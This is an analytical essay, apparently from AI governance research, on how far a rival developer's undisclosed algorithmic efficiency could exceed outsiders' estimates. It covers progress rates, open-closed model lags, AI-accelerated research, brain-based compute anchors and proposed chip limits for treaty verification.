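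If developers train their models for well-known benchmarks, scores rise faster than general ability, which also makes the measured rate too high. The Rosetta Stone paper checked for this by comparing benchmarks that leading developers report in their own publications with benchmarks that they don't. Models scored 0.12 capability units higher on the first group. The most capable models gain about 0.55 units a year, so the difference equals two or three months of progress, and it was not statistically significant. This suggests that the distortion is modest, although the check would miss any preparation that raises scores on both groups.

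### Gains that grow with the size of the run

None of these methods shows which inventions produced the gains. Ho points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are almost six years apart, so a rate of 10× a year would make the newer model about a million times as efficient. Their designs do not look different enough to explain such a gain. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) used experiments to try to account for the 22,000-fold gain reported by Ho et al.

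Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern Transformer, swapped single parts for alternatives, such as a different optimiser (the rule for adjusting the parameters) or a different way of encoding word order, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than 2×. All of them together, including the switch from the older LSTM networks to Transformers, reduced it by 7.9×. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7×, so the improvements partly overlap, and multiplying a list of published improvements will overestimate the total. They then included generous figures from other papers for things they had not tested: 2× for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, 3× for better data and about 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens. That brought the total to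 about 76×, which is still 290 times too small.

Their explanation is that the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows with the size of the training run. The current version of the paper puts the advantage at 7.9× and 29× at the two points where Epoch AI quoted 6.3× and 26×. Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical size for a notable model in 2023, it reaches about 352×. A further 3.7×, which also grows with scale, comes from a correction in 2022, when developers learned that their models had been too large for the amount of text they trained on. With 2.6× for everything else, the total is about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year, only 6.5× below the total from Ho et al.

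This is again a long extrapolation, and a better-tuned LSTM might have narrowed the gap. But the two gains that grow with scale still made up most of the total when the researchers varied the difference in slope by 25% in either direction.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of the historical rate of efficiency improvement came from building larger models with methods that already existed. A developer that adopted the Transformer in 2018 and then changed only the size of its runs would become more efficient every year when measured against an LSTM, but not when measured against the 2018 Transformer. In the paper's example, one series of models gains 63% a year or nothing, depending on the reference.

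The sensible reference for an outsider is its own current methods, which already include much of the historical gain. A rival whose runs stay the same size should also improve more slowly than the headline rates suggest. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of only 20× over about a decade at 10^16 FLOP. Their finding is also a concern, because a new method could do worse than the old one in small experiments and still outperform it at scale.

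Critics object that Gundlach and colleagues tested about half a dozen of the more than forty innovations the field has produced. The critics' list includes the Muon optimiser, which they estimate gives about a 2× gain by itself, and many features of DeepSeek's recent models. Gundlach and colleagues stopped at 2023 because they wanted to explain the 22,000× estimate, which also stopped there. That is a fair reason, but it leaves the rate since 2023 open, and the study does not cover reinforcement learning, now a large part of post-training.

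A sceptical blog post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, estimates that the core learning algorithm has improved by less than 10× since 2018, excluding the Transformer itself, even after allowing for some of the missing innovations. It checks this against nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 for $73 of computing, compared with roughly $43,000 for the original in 2019. The post divides this 600-fold saving into 6× from cheaper hardware, 8× from better data, 5× from better learning algorithms and 2.5× from engineering. Only the data and the algorithms reduce the FLOP count, so the efficiency gain is about 40× in seven years, or 1.7× a year. The division is guesswork by someone who claims no expertise, but the 600-fold total is hard to dispute.

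*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, September 2026) gives the newest estimate. Patel and Han collected one public model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of them, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, the newest dataset gave a 12× efficiency gain over the oldest, and the newest recipe gave a 3.7× gain. Together they improved efficiency by 1.57× a year (one-standard-deviation interval 1.49× to 1.65×). That is about 15× over six years, compared with the 44× that multiplying the two gains would give.

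Patel and Han expected their estimate to fall below 3× because their runs were too small to show gains that appear only at scale, and they left out synthetic data and expert-written material. They also suspect that filtering data carefully matters less for large models, which can absorb poor text along with good. That would make their figure too high for the frontier, so it is not clear whether the figure is too low overall, or by how much. The narrow interval mostly reflects how precisely they could repeat their own experiment, and it covers only public recipes and data.

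These experiments make it hard to believe that better methods alone improve efficiency by anything like 10× a year in small pre-training runs. They do not refute Ho's guess or Scher's forecast, which cover larger models, post-training, and distillation from stronger models. A central estimate of 10× to 20× a year for catch-up is defensible, though the evidence is poor. Nobody has measured the frontier rate for current models well enough to give a figure with much confidence.

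An 80% interval leaves a 10% chance that the true value is above its upper end, so Ho's 50× and Scher's 200× are high estimates in the sense used here. Over two years at the same rate, these would become 2,500× and 40,000×. Two informed people who broadly agree on the central figure would then differ by a factor of 16 on the high one, and progress could exceed either estimate.

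## How large an undisclosed lead could be

An outsider who applies a field-wide rate of progress to a rival assumes that the rival has no methods beyond those outsiders know about. The undisclosed lead corrects for that assumption. It is the factor U by which a developer's real algorithmic efficiency exceeds what outsiders can infer from published work and released models:

A = A_inferred × U

The developer's effective compute is then C × A_inferred × U. Of the two hypothetical rivals that declared identical runs, X had a U of 1 and Y had a U of 30.

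### Converting time into compute

People who follow the industry usually state leads in months. To turn months into a factor, suppose that methods improve r-fold a year and that the developer already has the methods everyone else will have in t years. Then

U = r^t

The table uses three yearly rates from the previous section: the older estimate of 3× for pre-training, Ho's best guess of 10× for all training, and 50×, the upper end of his interval.

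| Lead in time | At 3× a year | At 10× a year | At 50× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 months | 1.3× | 1.6× | 2.3× |
| 4 months | 1.4× | 2.2× | 3.7× |
| 7 months | 1.9× | 3.8× | 9.8× |
| 10 months | 2.5× | 6.8× | 26× |
| 1 year | 3× | 10× | 50× |
| 2 years | 9× | 100× | 2,500× |

The formula treats progress as smooth, but some methods bring sudden jumps. According to *How useful is the information you get*, a post by Buck and Anders on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, OpenAI kept the work behind o1 secret for about ten months. If progress is 10× a year, a ten-month lead is worth 6.8×, not far from Epoch AI's rough estimate that reasoning methods cut the necessary pre-training tenfold. At 3× a year, the same lead is worth only 2.5×. A lead of a few weeks would also be worth about tenfold if the discovery came during those weeks.

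### Differences between developers

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured how much developers differ at the same date. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They then fitted the equation

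ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀ C + δ + ν + ε

where y is the model's score after a correction for guessing. The term δ is the same for all models released in the same period, ν is the same for all models from one developer, and ε is whatever remains for the individual model. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, which keeps rising steadily when the score itself flattens out near 100%.

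The estimate of β was 0.79, so a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. A term of size x therefore has the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(x/0.79). Microsoft's developer term, for example, was 1.41, which makes its compute about 60 times as productive as that of the small developers used as the baseline.

Nvidia had the largest developer effect, at about 61×, roughly 27 times that of DeepSeek, which had one of the smallest among well-known developers, at 2.3×. Progress shared by all developers amounted to 7.5× between the first period and the last. The midpoints of those periods are a little over a year and a half apart, so the shared progress was roughly 3.5× a year, close to Ho et al.'s older figure.

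Models from the same developer also differed widely in efficiency. After removing the effects of compute, date and developer, Mertens and colleagues found that a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of its compute on MMLU-Pro as one at the 10th. On MATH Level 5, the hardest MATH problems, the gap was 186×. If these differences follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, one model in a hundred is at least about 29 times as efficient as its developer's typical model on MMLU-Pro, and about 115 times on MATH Level 5. An outsider who knew a rival's usual efficiency exactly would still be this uncertain about its next model.

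Some of the spread comes from factors other than skill. Errors in the compute figures and the effects of tuning a model for the test also end up in ε. The 809 models represent fewer than 809 separate training runs, because 770 of the models on the leaderboard that supplied most of the data derive from 211 base models. Mertens and colleagues count teacher models as part of a developer's advantage, so some of the 61× comes from compute that somebody else used. This probably accounts for part of Microsoft's figure, since phi-4 relied heavily on text from GPT-4o.

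The study is least informative about the companies most like a secretive rival. Compute figures for the largest closed models are outsiders' guesses, and the developer effects for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not statistically significant. OpenAI's central estimate is about 10×, but its standard error implies a 95% interval from about 0.2× to 550×, even if β is exactly right. Mertens and colleagues also left out reasoning models because they had no data on the compute those models use while answering.

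### The largest models and the smallest

Compute explains 80–90% of the performance of the best models in the study. Llama 2 70B scored highest in the first period and GPT-4.5 scored highest in the last, with nearly 5,000 times as much training compute by the study's estimate. Mertens and colleagues conclude from this that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without superior access to compute.

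Their result for small models looks very different. They looked for the smallest model at each date that reached a corrected score of 15%, a low bar. Over the period, the compute needed fell 50-fold among the major developers and nearly 8,000-fold when they included small developers.

Both results can be true, but they lead to opposite conclusions for a state that wants a ceiling on a rival's capability. If the state worries that a rival will overtake it, the frontier result is reassuring, because a rival with far less compute has seldom had the best model. A treaty with a fixed capability line is closer to the second case. The compute needed to reach the line falls over time, and the largest reductions happened at levels of capability that the leading models had already passed. A ceiling based on the frontier result would therefore be too low for such a treaty.

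The frontier result is also only partly reassuring. Between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, shared progress and OpenAI's company advantage together added 1.0 to the log-odds, compared with 2.9 from compute. By the study's conversion rate, that 1.0 is equivalent to about 18 times the compute, so a ceiling that ignored it would be too low by that factor.

GPT-4.5 did not get the full benefit, because its own model effect was 1.3 lower than Llama 2 70B's. So GPT-4.5 was about 44 times less efficient, by its developer's usual standard, than Llama 2 70B was by Meta's. This fits the story of GPT-5, in which OpenAI applied its newest methods to a smaller run first. Developers seem to have been at their least efficient on their largest runs, and the data contain no model that combined the best efficiency with the most compute. The 80–90% describes what developers did with their largest runs, and a rival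 could do better with the same compute. (The selection bias that Whitfill described could also distort the regression's estimate of how much compute contributes.)

### Evidence for short leads

The usual evidence that secrets don't last is the small gap between closed models and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, slightly more than its earlier estimate of three months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time between each open release and the first public closed model that had scored as high. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out, Kimi K3 was 95 and Amazon's Ergo was 175. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its developer published the weights in November 2026.

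*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) compares open and closed models in three eras, each with its own tests. In each era a closed developer jumped ahead and the others worked out how it had done so. They needed about half as long each time as in the era before. Open developers took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which began the era of models that carry out long tasks with tools.

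Methods spread when researchers change employers, gossip, or rebuild other people's results from sparse public descriptions. Epoch AI cites AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, which a small academic team nearly reproduced within seven months. Epoch AI also suggests that rivals try harder once they know something is possible. Several laboratories followed OpenAI with reasoning models within months, sometimes using several times less training compute.

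Buck, a researcher who knows many people at the leading companies, guesses that working inside one of them would teach him about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. The median guess among company staff he asked was similar. At 10× a year, a 2.5-month lead amounts to only 1.6×. However, he was judging information useful for AI safety, and he thinks secrets about algorithms have mattered least for that purpose.

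But the lag between open and closed models depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though the companies that host open models for testers may run them badly, which would inflate the gap on private benchmarks. With that correction, a lag of four months becomes nearly eight, or a lead of up to 4.6× if growth is 10× a year. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, moved 60% of its index to private tests or hidden answers in October 2026, and the best open model fell from 3 points behind the leader to 12, according to ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*. The new index also gave more weight to practical tasks, so the private tests and hidden answers may not explain the whole change.

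Narrower comparisons also show longer lags. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open model matched closed models from more than half a year earlier. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and by as many as 14. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* estimates that the gap could reach nine months as American companies make distillation harder and China's access to chips tightens.

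A more basic difficulty is that the lag measures capability, which depends on both compute and methods. Suppose an open model matches what the closed leader had four months ago and took a tenth of the training compute of the leader's current model. If the leader's training runs grow 5× a year and its methods improve 3× to 10× a year, four months of growth multiplies its effective compute by about 2.5 to 3.7. The open model used ten times less compute but is only 2.5 to 3.7 times behind in effective compute, so its developer looks 3 to 4 times more efficient than the leader.

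That is roughly the advantage Epoch AI thinks a follower can get from distillation. A follower with worse methods may still show a short lag because the leader's model helped train it. Buck and Anders therefore say the open–closed gap understates how far behind open developers are in algorithms.

### Evidence for long leads

Developers can hold back a finished model for months before releasing it. Cloutier and colleagues say that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it. At growth of 10× a year, that delay amounts to a lead of about 4×. They estimate a delay of 114 days for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, assuming training ended in mid-February 2026, which amounts to a lead of about 2× at the same growth rate.

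Developers have also kept methods to themselves. According to Buck and Anders, people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew about the 2022 correction to model sizes, worth about 3.7× in Gundlach's estimate, before Google DeepMind published it. Buck has also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed the other companies already knew how to train reasoning models. If so, OpenAI did not know it had a lead and could not have disclosed it under a treaty.

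Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that every leading company regularly finds ways to save compute, many worth about 1.2×, some about 2× and occasionally one worth about 10×. A developer that kept one large discovery and two medium ones to itself would have a lead of up to 40×, though the lead would be smaller if the gains overlapped as they did in Gundlach's experiments.

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, quotes Amodei's figures and adds a reason why outsiders might miss the large discoveries. His team tested several known improvements on a small model of 165 million parameters. Three that work at any scale gave a combined gain of about 3.5×. Others gave nothing at that size or made the model worse, which fits Gundlach's finding that the largest gains grow with scale. Tom Davidson, who disagrees, replies that researchers can extrapolate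 from smaller runs. Josephson answers that the "small" experiments at leading laboratories now use dozens or hundreds of top chips. A government with large clusters of its own is much more likely than a university to find what its rival found.

Developers are publishing model weights later and less often. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, which summarises work by the analyst firm RedMonk, reports that Meta released the weights of Llama 2 on the day it announced the model, took 96 days to release those of Llama 3.1, and has since moved to closed models with Muse Spark. RedMonk thinks the reasons for delay have shifted from safety checks to commercial considerations.

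A closed state programme could cut off nearly all of the channels through which methods spread. It would sell no model for others to distil or test, its staff would not leave for competitors, and nobody outside would know that a new method worked and was worth looking for. In a precedent from cryptography, Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out an encryption scheme in 1973 that academics rediscovered and published in 1977. GCHQ kept his work secret until 1997. If algorithmic efficiency improved 3× a year, a four-year lead would be equivalent to 81× more compute, and at 10× a year it would be equivalent to 10,000×.

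The comparison with Cocks probably overstates the risk. A handful of mathematicians could do his work on paper, whereas AI methods need expensive experiments, and many companies are looking for the same methods. A closed programme also can't easily hire from companies abroad, and it learns little from users. Epoch AI expects most important innovations to come from the organisations with the most compute and the best-paid researchers, and a secret programme may have neither.

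### Developers that release nothing

Suppose an outsider has good efficiency estimates for ten developers, as Mertens and colleagues do for some of the developers they study, and wants an upper bound on the efficiency of an eleventh that has released nothing. If the outsider has no reason to think the eleventh is better or worse than the rest, it is equally likely to hold any of the eleven ranks. The highest of the ten estimates is therefore only a high estimate for the eleventh, which has a 1 in 11 chance, or about 9%, of exceeding it. Reducing that chance to 1% by the same reasoning would take 99 comparable developers, far more than train models near the frontier.

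Even the 9% depends on the assumption that silent developers resemble the sample, which is hard to defend because developers choose whether to disclose. Developers with exceptional methods have more to lose by publishing, which would make the silent group better than the sample, but those with embarrassing models also have reason to stay silent, which would make it worse. Nobody has data to settle which effect is larger, and the answer may differ between a company and a ministry of defence.

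Past secrets are also a biased sample. Outsiders know that OpenAI kept its reasoning method secret for ten months because OpenAI eventually released o1. Any list of known leads omits methods that are still secret, and those kept secret longest are the most likely to be missing. An average of known leads will therefore underestimate how long leads last.

The sample is still useful for a central estimate, and it shows that competent developers who read the same papers can differ tenfold or more in efficiency. Staff at a closed programme can read those papers too, so if they are capable, the programme should seldom fall far behind public methods. This gives a rough minimum for its efficiency but no maximum.

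### AI systems that speed up research

The conversion from months to compute assumes that a developer improves at the same rate as the field. That assumption weakens if the developer's own AI systems do much of its research, because outsiders often can't use the best systems. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought that the gains from using AI in research were "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", though likely to grow within a few years.

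By September, Anthropic claimed that its Claude models "lead" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). That figure is the company's measure of its own product. Better evidence came in November from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR spent 11 weeks with access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. Its main finding was that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change, and it attributed most of the change to AI.

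Earlier estimates of the speed-up were lower. The newsletter writer thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that six weeks before, Anthropic's document on Claude Opus 5.5 had put it at 1.5× or more, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15× to 1.3× for the year. The doubling shows up when the data include unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October 2026. From released models alone, one can still argue that there was a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and no sustained acceleration.

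METR's result covers one company over one year, and its interval includes speed-ups well below a doubling. In informal METR polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but the company as a whole clearly did not move 12 times as fast. The most informative evidence is largely missing from the published report because Anthropic redacted it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying the details could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That at least suggests Anthropic believes it has methods its competitors lack.

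A doubling in the growth of capability means far more than a doubling in the growth of efficiency. If capability rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, and training compute keeps growing by a factor g a year, then speeding up the growth of capability by a factor m changes the yearly gain in efficiency from r to

r′ = r^m × g^(m−1)

since better methods have to supply all of the extra growth. With g = 5 and m = 1.9, a rate of 3× a year becomes about 34×, and a rate of 10× becomes about 340×. At the bottom of METR's interval, m = 1.5, they become about 12× and 71×. These figures are rough. Anthropic's own compute may not have grown fivefold, and part of the rise in scores may come from longer reasoning at inference or from more training aimed at the benchmarks.

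On the figures for m = 1.9, a four-month lead is worth 3.2×, up from 1.4×, or 7×, up from 2.2×. The error also grows over time. An outsider who kept assuming 3× a year after a rival had reached 34× would underestimate the rival's efficiency 11-fold after one year, even if the rival started with no lead.

The outsider could notice the change early if the rival kept releasing its best models, but Buck and Anders expect it not to. A company that is comfortably ahead because its AI speeds up its research has less need to release anything. An outsider with equally good AI systems would also speed up its research and probably find some of the same methods, so the lead would grow fastest against states without such systems.

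## Limits that hold whatever the algorithm

Every ceiling so far has depended on A_max, a claim about how good the rival's methods can be. An outsider would not need that claim if it knew the minimum compute that any method needs to reach a given capability. A rival that truthfully declared less than this minimum could not have the capability.

The minimum compute an ability requires is hard to establish. A developer can show that 10^25 FLOP is enough for some ability by training one model that has it, but showing that 10^25 FLOP is necessary means ruling out every method that uses less compute, including methods nobody has invented. Mathematicians can do this for narrow tasks, such as sorting a list by comparing pairs of items, but nobody has done it for anything like writing software or running a laboratory. Nearly all published estimates of the compute needed for advanced AI are therefore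 estimates of what would be enough.

### The direct approach

Epoch AI published one such estimate in 2023 and called its method the direct approach. The method starts from the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, which predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters N and training tokens D:

L = L₀ + 406 × N^(−0.34) + 411 × D^(−0.28)

The part of the loss above L₀ reflects how far the model's text differs from human text. As it shrinks, a judge has to read more to tell the two apart. Epoch AI asked how much compute would produce a model whose scientific papers an expert could not reliably distinguish from real ones, assuming such a model could do the science. Its staff estimated that the model's text would have to pass as human over 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, and guessed that human judges need about 53 times as much text as a perfect statistician. For a paper of 10,000 tokens, the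 model would then have to fool the perfect statistician for only about 190 tokens, and the scaling law gives the compute needed for that.

Epoch AI calls the result a "soft-upper bound" on the requirement, because imitating human writing may be a wasteful way to get good reasoning. A model could reason well and still write in a recognisably odd style. To allow for this, Epoch AI multiplied the distance between its estimates and 10^25 FLOP by 5/7 on a logarithmic scale, so that 10^32 becomes 10^30. It thought the original bound was unlikely to be more than a few powers of ten too high if today's kind of language model remained dominant. The estimates also assume the methods of 2023. An outsider who subtracted a few powers of ten and treated the result as the minimum requirement would again be making a claim about the rival's methods.

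### Estimates from the human brain

The human brain might seem to offer a limit that doesn't depend on AI methods. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and estimated how many operations a computer would need to reproduce what neurons and their connections do. He found 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second plausible as an amount that would be enough. A person takes about 10^9 seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity, so

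(10^13 to 10^17) × 10^9 = 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, assumed that the brain runs at 10^15 FLOP per second and estimated that it performs 10^24 FLOP from birth to adulthood, which she called the lifetime anchor. Grok 4's training run used about 500 times as much.

Carlsmith warns that his methods don't directly show the minimum compute a task needs, since the most efficient way to do the task may not resemble the brain's. Even his physics-based method gives only an upper bound on that minimum. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, so the brain's energy supply caps how much computing it can do. Since the brain works within that cap, more compute can't be strictly necessary, though less might be enough.

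Another objection is that babies don't start from nothing. Cotra suggests that evolution may have given them a head start with faces, the structure of language and the behaviour of objects. She estimates that animal brains have done around 10^41 FLOP of computing since the first neurons. The lifetime figure leaves all of it out, much as a developer's count can leave out a teacher model. This suggests that engineers would need far more than 10^24 FLOP, but that is reassuring only if a rival has to repeat the search in every run. The human genome holds only about 750 megabytes of information, which is easy to copy once found. A developer that had found something equivalent through earlier research could build it into each new model, and a declaration covering only the final run would omit the search.

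The brain also shows what is possible, but people may not know how to build it. Cotra therefore moved her median up a thousandfold to 10^27 FLOP, a choice she calls somewhat arbitrary. One reason was that GPT-3 had trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft, had practised for 10,000 lifetimes. Another was that manufactured things tend to take 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy to make as their natural counterparts. She doubted that the lifetime anchor was the right guide, partly because companies could already afford runs near that size and had not produced a transformative model, meaning one with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution. The largest runs are now close to 10^27 FLOP, with better methods than existed in 2020, and no model has yet had such an impact. Present methods probably fall well short of the brain, but that is weak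 evidence about a secret method.

Cotra's forecast has since been partly tested. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, she came close on spending and the price of computing but assumed that algorithmic efficiency would improve about 30% a year, while a later estimate put it at 200%. Over six years, that difference compounds to a factor of about 150. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, had objected that a new paradigm would make the calculation irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten thinks nothing that drastic has happened. That counts in favour of compute-based forecasts, but a ceiling meant to hold for any algorithm has to cover such a paradigm even if it never arrives.

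### How far efficiency could still rise

Physics sets firm limits on chips. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that Landauer's principle allows about 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule, compared with about 10^13 today, and that reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, might go further. These limits constrain how many operations a rival can perform, but not how much capability it gets from each one. The declaration already gives the number of operations.

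The most detailed estimate of efficiency itself is in Davidson and Houlden (2025), *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*. They assume that the first AI able to automate all AI research will take about 10^28 FLOP to train and, when running, will match a human expert per operation. On the lifetime estimate, that AI would be 10,000 times less efficient at learning than a person, though they give a range of 100 to a million. They then ask how much more efficient than a person a learner could be.

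| Possible improvement on human learning | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Far more data for each connection in the brain | 10× to 100,000× |
| Learning time spent only on relevant material | 3× to 10× |
| Better teaching material | 3× to 300× |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3× to 100× |
| Combining the best of human genetic variation | 3× to 10× |
| Better learning rules | 3× to 30× |
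| Better coordination between copies | 3× to 10× |

The first row applies Hoffmann and colleagues' rule of about 20 tokens per parameter to a brain with some 10^14 connections and perhaps 10^9 moments of experience. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that language models may be a poor guide to brains. Multiplying the rows gives a gain of about 10^4 to 10^14, but Davidson and Houlden cut the top to 10^10 because some rows may count the same gain twice. Including the gap between AI and people brings the total to 10^6 to 10^16, and they allow another factor of 1,000 when they start from 2025 methods.

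Much of this is guesswork, as they acknowledge. Forethought's figure of about 10^12 rests partly on their work and partly on an assumption that GPT-6 would take 10^29 FLOP to train. The training compute reported for GPT-6 Astra is about a hundred times smaller, which by the same reasoning would lower the figure to about 10^10. Epoch AI's 2023 forecast also capped algorithmic gains, based on a staff poll. Its settings imply a median cap of about 160,000× over 2023 methods, with a 10% chance that the cap is below about 180× and a 10% chance that it is above 10^12.

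Davidson and Houlden's range puts the ceiling on effective compute for a declared run of 10^26 FLOP somewhere between 10^32 and 10^42 FLOP. To keep a rival below a given capability line, a treaty would have to set its limit at that line divided by the possible efficiency gain. If the line is 10^27 FLOP at present efficiency, allowing for a gain of 10^6 would put the limit at 10^21 FLOP, which one A100 chip performs in about five weeks. Allowing for a gain of 10^16 would put it at 10^11 FLOP, which the same chip performs in less than a millisecond. Nobody could train anything useful under that limit, because a model with a trillion parameters needs about 2 × 10^12 operations just to process one token.

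Davidson and Houlden estimated how much more capability a fixed amount of compute could yield. The absurd result comes from using that estimate for how far the compute needed for a fixed capability could fall. They think it can fall much less, since nobody could train human-level AI with the operations GPT-4 uses for a single pass through its network. That number of operations is one of the few true lower bounds in the literature, and it is around a trillion times below the lifetime anchor. Nobody has shown where between the two the actual minimum lies.

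A rival may take many years to reach these limits. At the recent growth of about 10× a year in effective compute, Davidson and Houlden's range amounts to 6 to 16 years of progress. Full automation of AI research could shorten that. If it happened and compute stayed constant, they give roughly a 60% chance that at least three years of progress would fit into one year, a thousandfold gain from software alone, and roughly a 20% chance that at least ten years would, a gain of 10^10. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation, but it gives negotiators of a treaty meant to last decades enough reason not to dismiss the extreme figures.

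### Smaller gains for smaller runs

There is a good argument that the ceiling is much tighter for small runs, because Gundlach and colleagues found that the biggest known innovations help more as runs grow. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reads their projections as showing that algorithmic efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 for developers whose runs grew as they did in reality, but only 155-fold at a constant 10^18 FLOP. Those gains are equivalent to doubling about every 7 and 13 months respectively, which over a ten-year treaty would compound to roughly 140,000× and 600×.

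A hard limit on the size of runs would therefore stay effective for longer than the headline rates suggest. MIRI proposes a limit of 10^24 FLOP along with a ban on research into better methods. It justifies the ban partly by claiming that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold every year. If most of that fall depends on larger runs, the case for the ban is weaker. The same finding counts against plans that let training runs keep growing while holding algorithms back, because larger runs make new methods easier to notice.

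The argument lowers an outsider's estimate of A but doesn't set a maximum. The 155× figure covers only pre-training loss, on runs a million times smaller than MIRI's limit, and the gains would be larger at 10^24 FLOP. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably depends on scale too, but admits that nobody has measured this cleanly. At least one technique, filtering training data, helps small runs but stops helping large ones, according to research Forethought cites. Past researchers were mostly looking for methods that worked at the frontier. Under a strict limit, many would look for methods that work below it, so the record since 2017 may be a poor guide to what they would find.

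### A limit of eight chips

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, have proposed a limit with the extreme possibilities in mind. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. On the book's website, in *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, they accept that it would be illegal for individuals to own "more than (say) eight unmonitored H100 GPUs from 2024". The H100 is Nvidia's successor to the A100. The proposal covers top data-centre chips outside any monitoring scheme, though people often think it covers graphics cards of any kind, and the figure of eight is an example.

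They chose the number by weighing the harm of a limit that is too low against the harm of one that is too high, not by estimating A. They argue that if the limit is too low, a few people can't pursue interesting projects, and nine H100s would cost at least $270,000 anyway, but if it is too high, everyone dies. So they see no point in finding out exactly how large a data centre can be before it becomes dangerous. In *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the same site, they add that AI chips are specialised enough for governments to track with few side effects, and that only a few firms can make them.

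Eight H100s are a lot of computing power compared with a human brain. Each has a peak speed of roughly 10^15 FLOP per second, about Carlsmith's middle figure for a brain. At 40% utilisation, the eight would perform about 10^23 FLOP in a year and reach the lifetime anchor in about ten years. A method ten times as efficient as human learning would need only one year. The limit is far below what current methods need for a frontier model, but it doesn't rule out every algorithm. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to agree, since they also want to ban research and expect that advanced AI will not always need enormous computing power.

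Their argument from unequal losses has a gap as well. It favours a limit of four chips over eight, and one over four, so the number has to come from something else, presumably a judgement about how little compute a dangerous model could need. The argument also depends on how likely one thinks the catastrophe is. A government that thought it much less likely would care more about what the limit prevented, especially if it extended the same limit to its companies' training runs, where the losses would go well beyond a few people's projects.

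## Whether compute predicts particular dangerous capabilities when efficiency is known

The eight-chip proposal allows for unknown methods by setting the limit very low. If the outsider knew the rival's algorithmic efficiency (A) exactly, it wouldn't need to do that. It would also know the rival's effective compute (E), and so roughly how capable the rival's model is in general. But a government usually has narrower worries, such as whether the model can find flaws in power grid software, help someone make a biological weapon, or do the work of AI researchers.

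Efficiency here is measured by broad performance, such as loss or an average over many tests. Knowing the rival's efficiency at finding software flaws would directly answer the question about that capability, but an outsider could learn it only by testing the rival's model on that task.

### From loss to test scores

Loss falls smoothly as compute grows, but test scores stay near the level of guessing while a model is too weak for the questions, climb as it improves, and flatten out near 100%. Researchers usually describe this with an S-shaped curve. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the version behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which turns results on many benchmarks into one number for a model's general ability:

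score = 1 / (1 + e^(−q(K − D)))

K is the model's general ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and q is the slope, which sets how fast the score rises with K. A model should score 50% when K equals D. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

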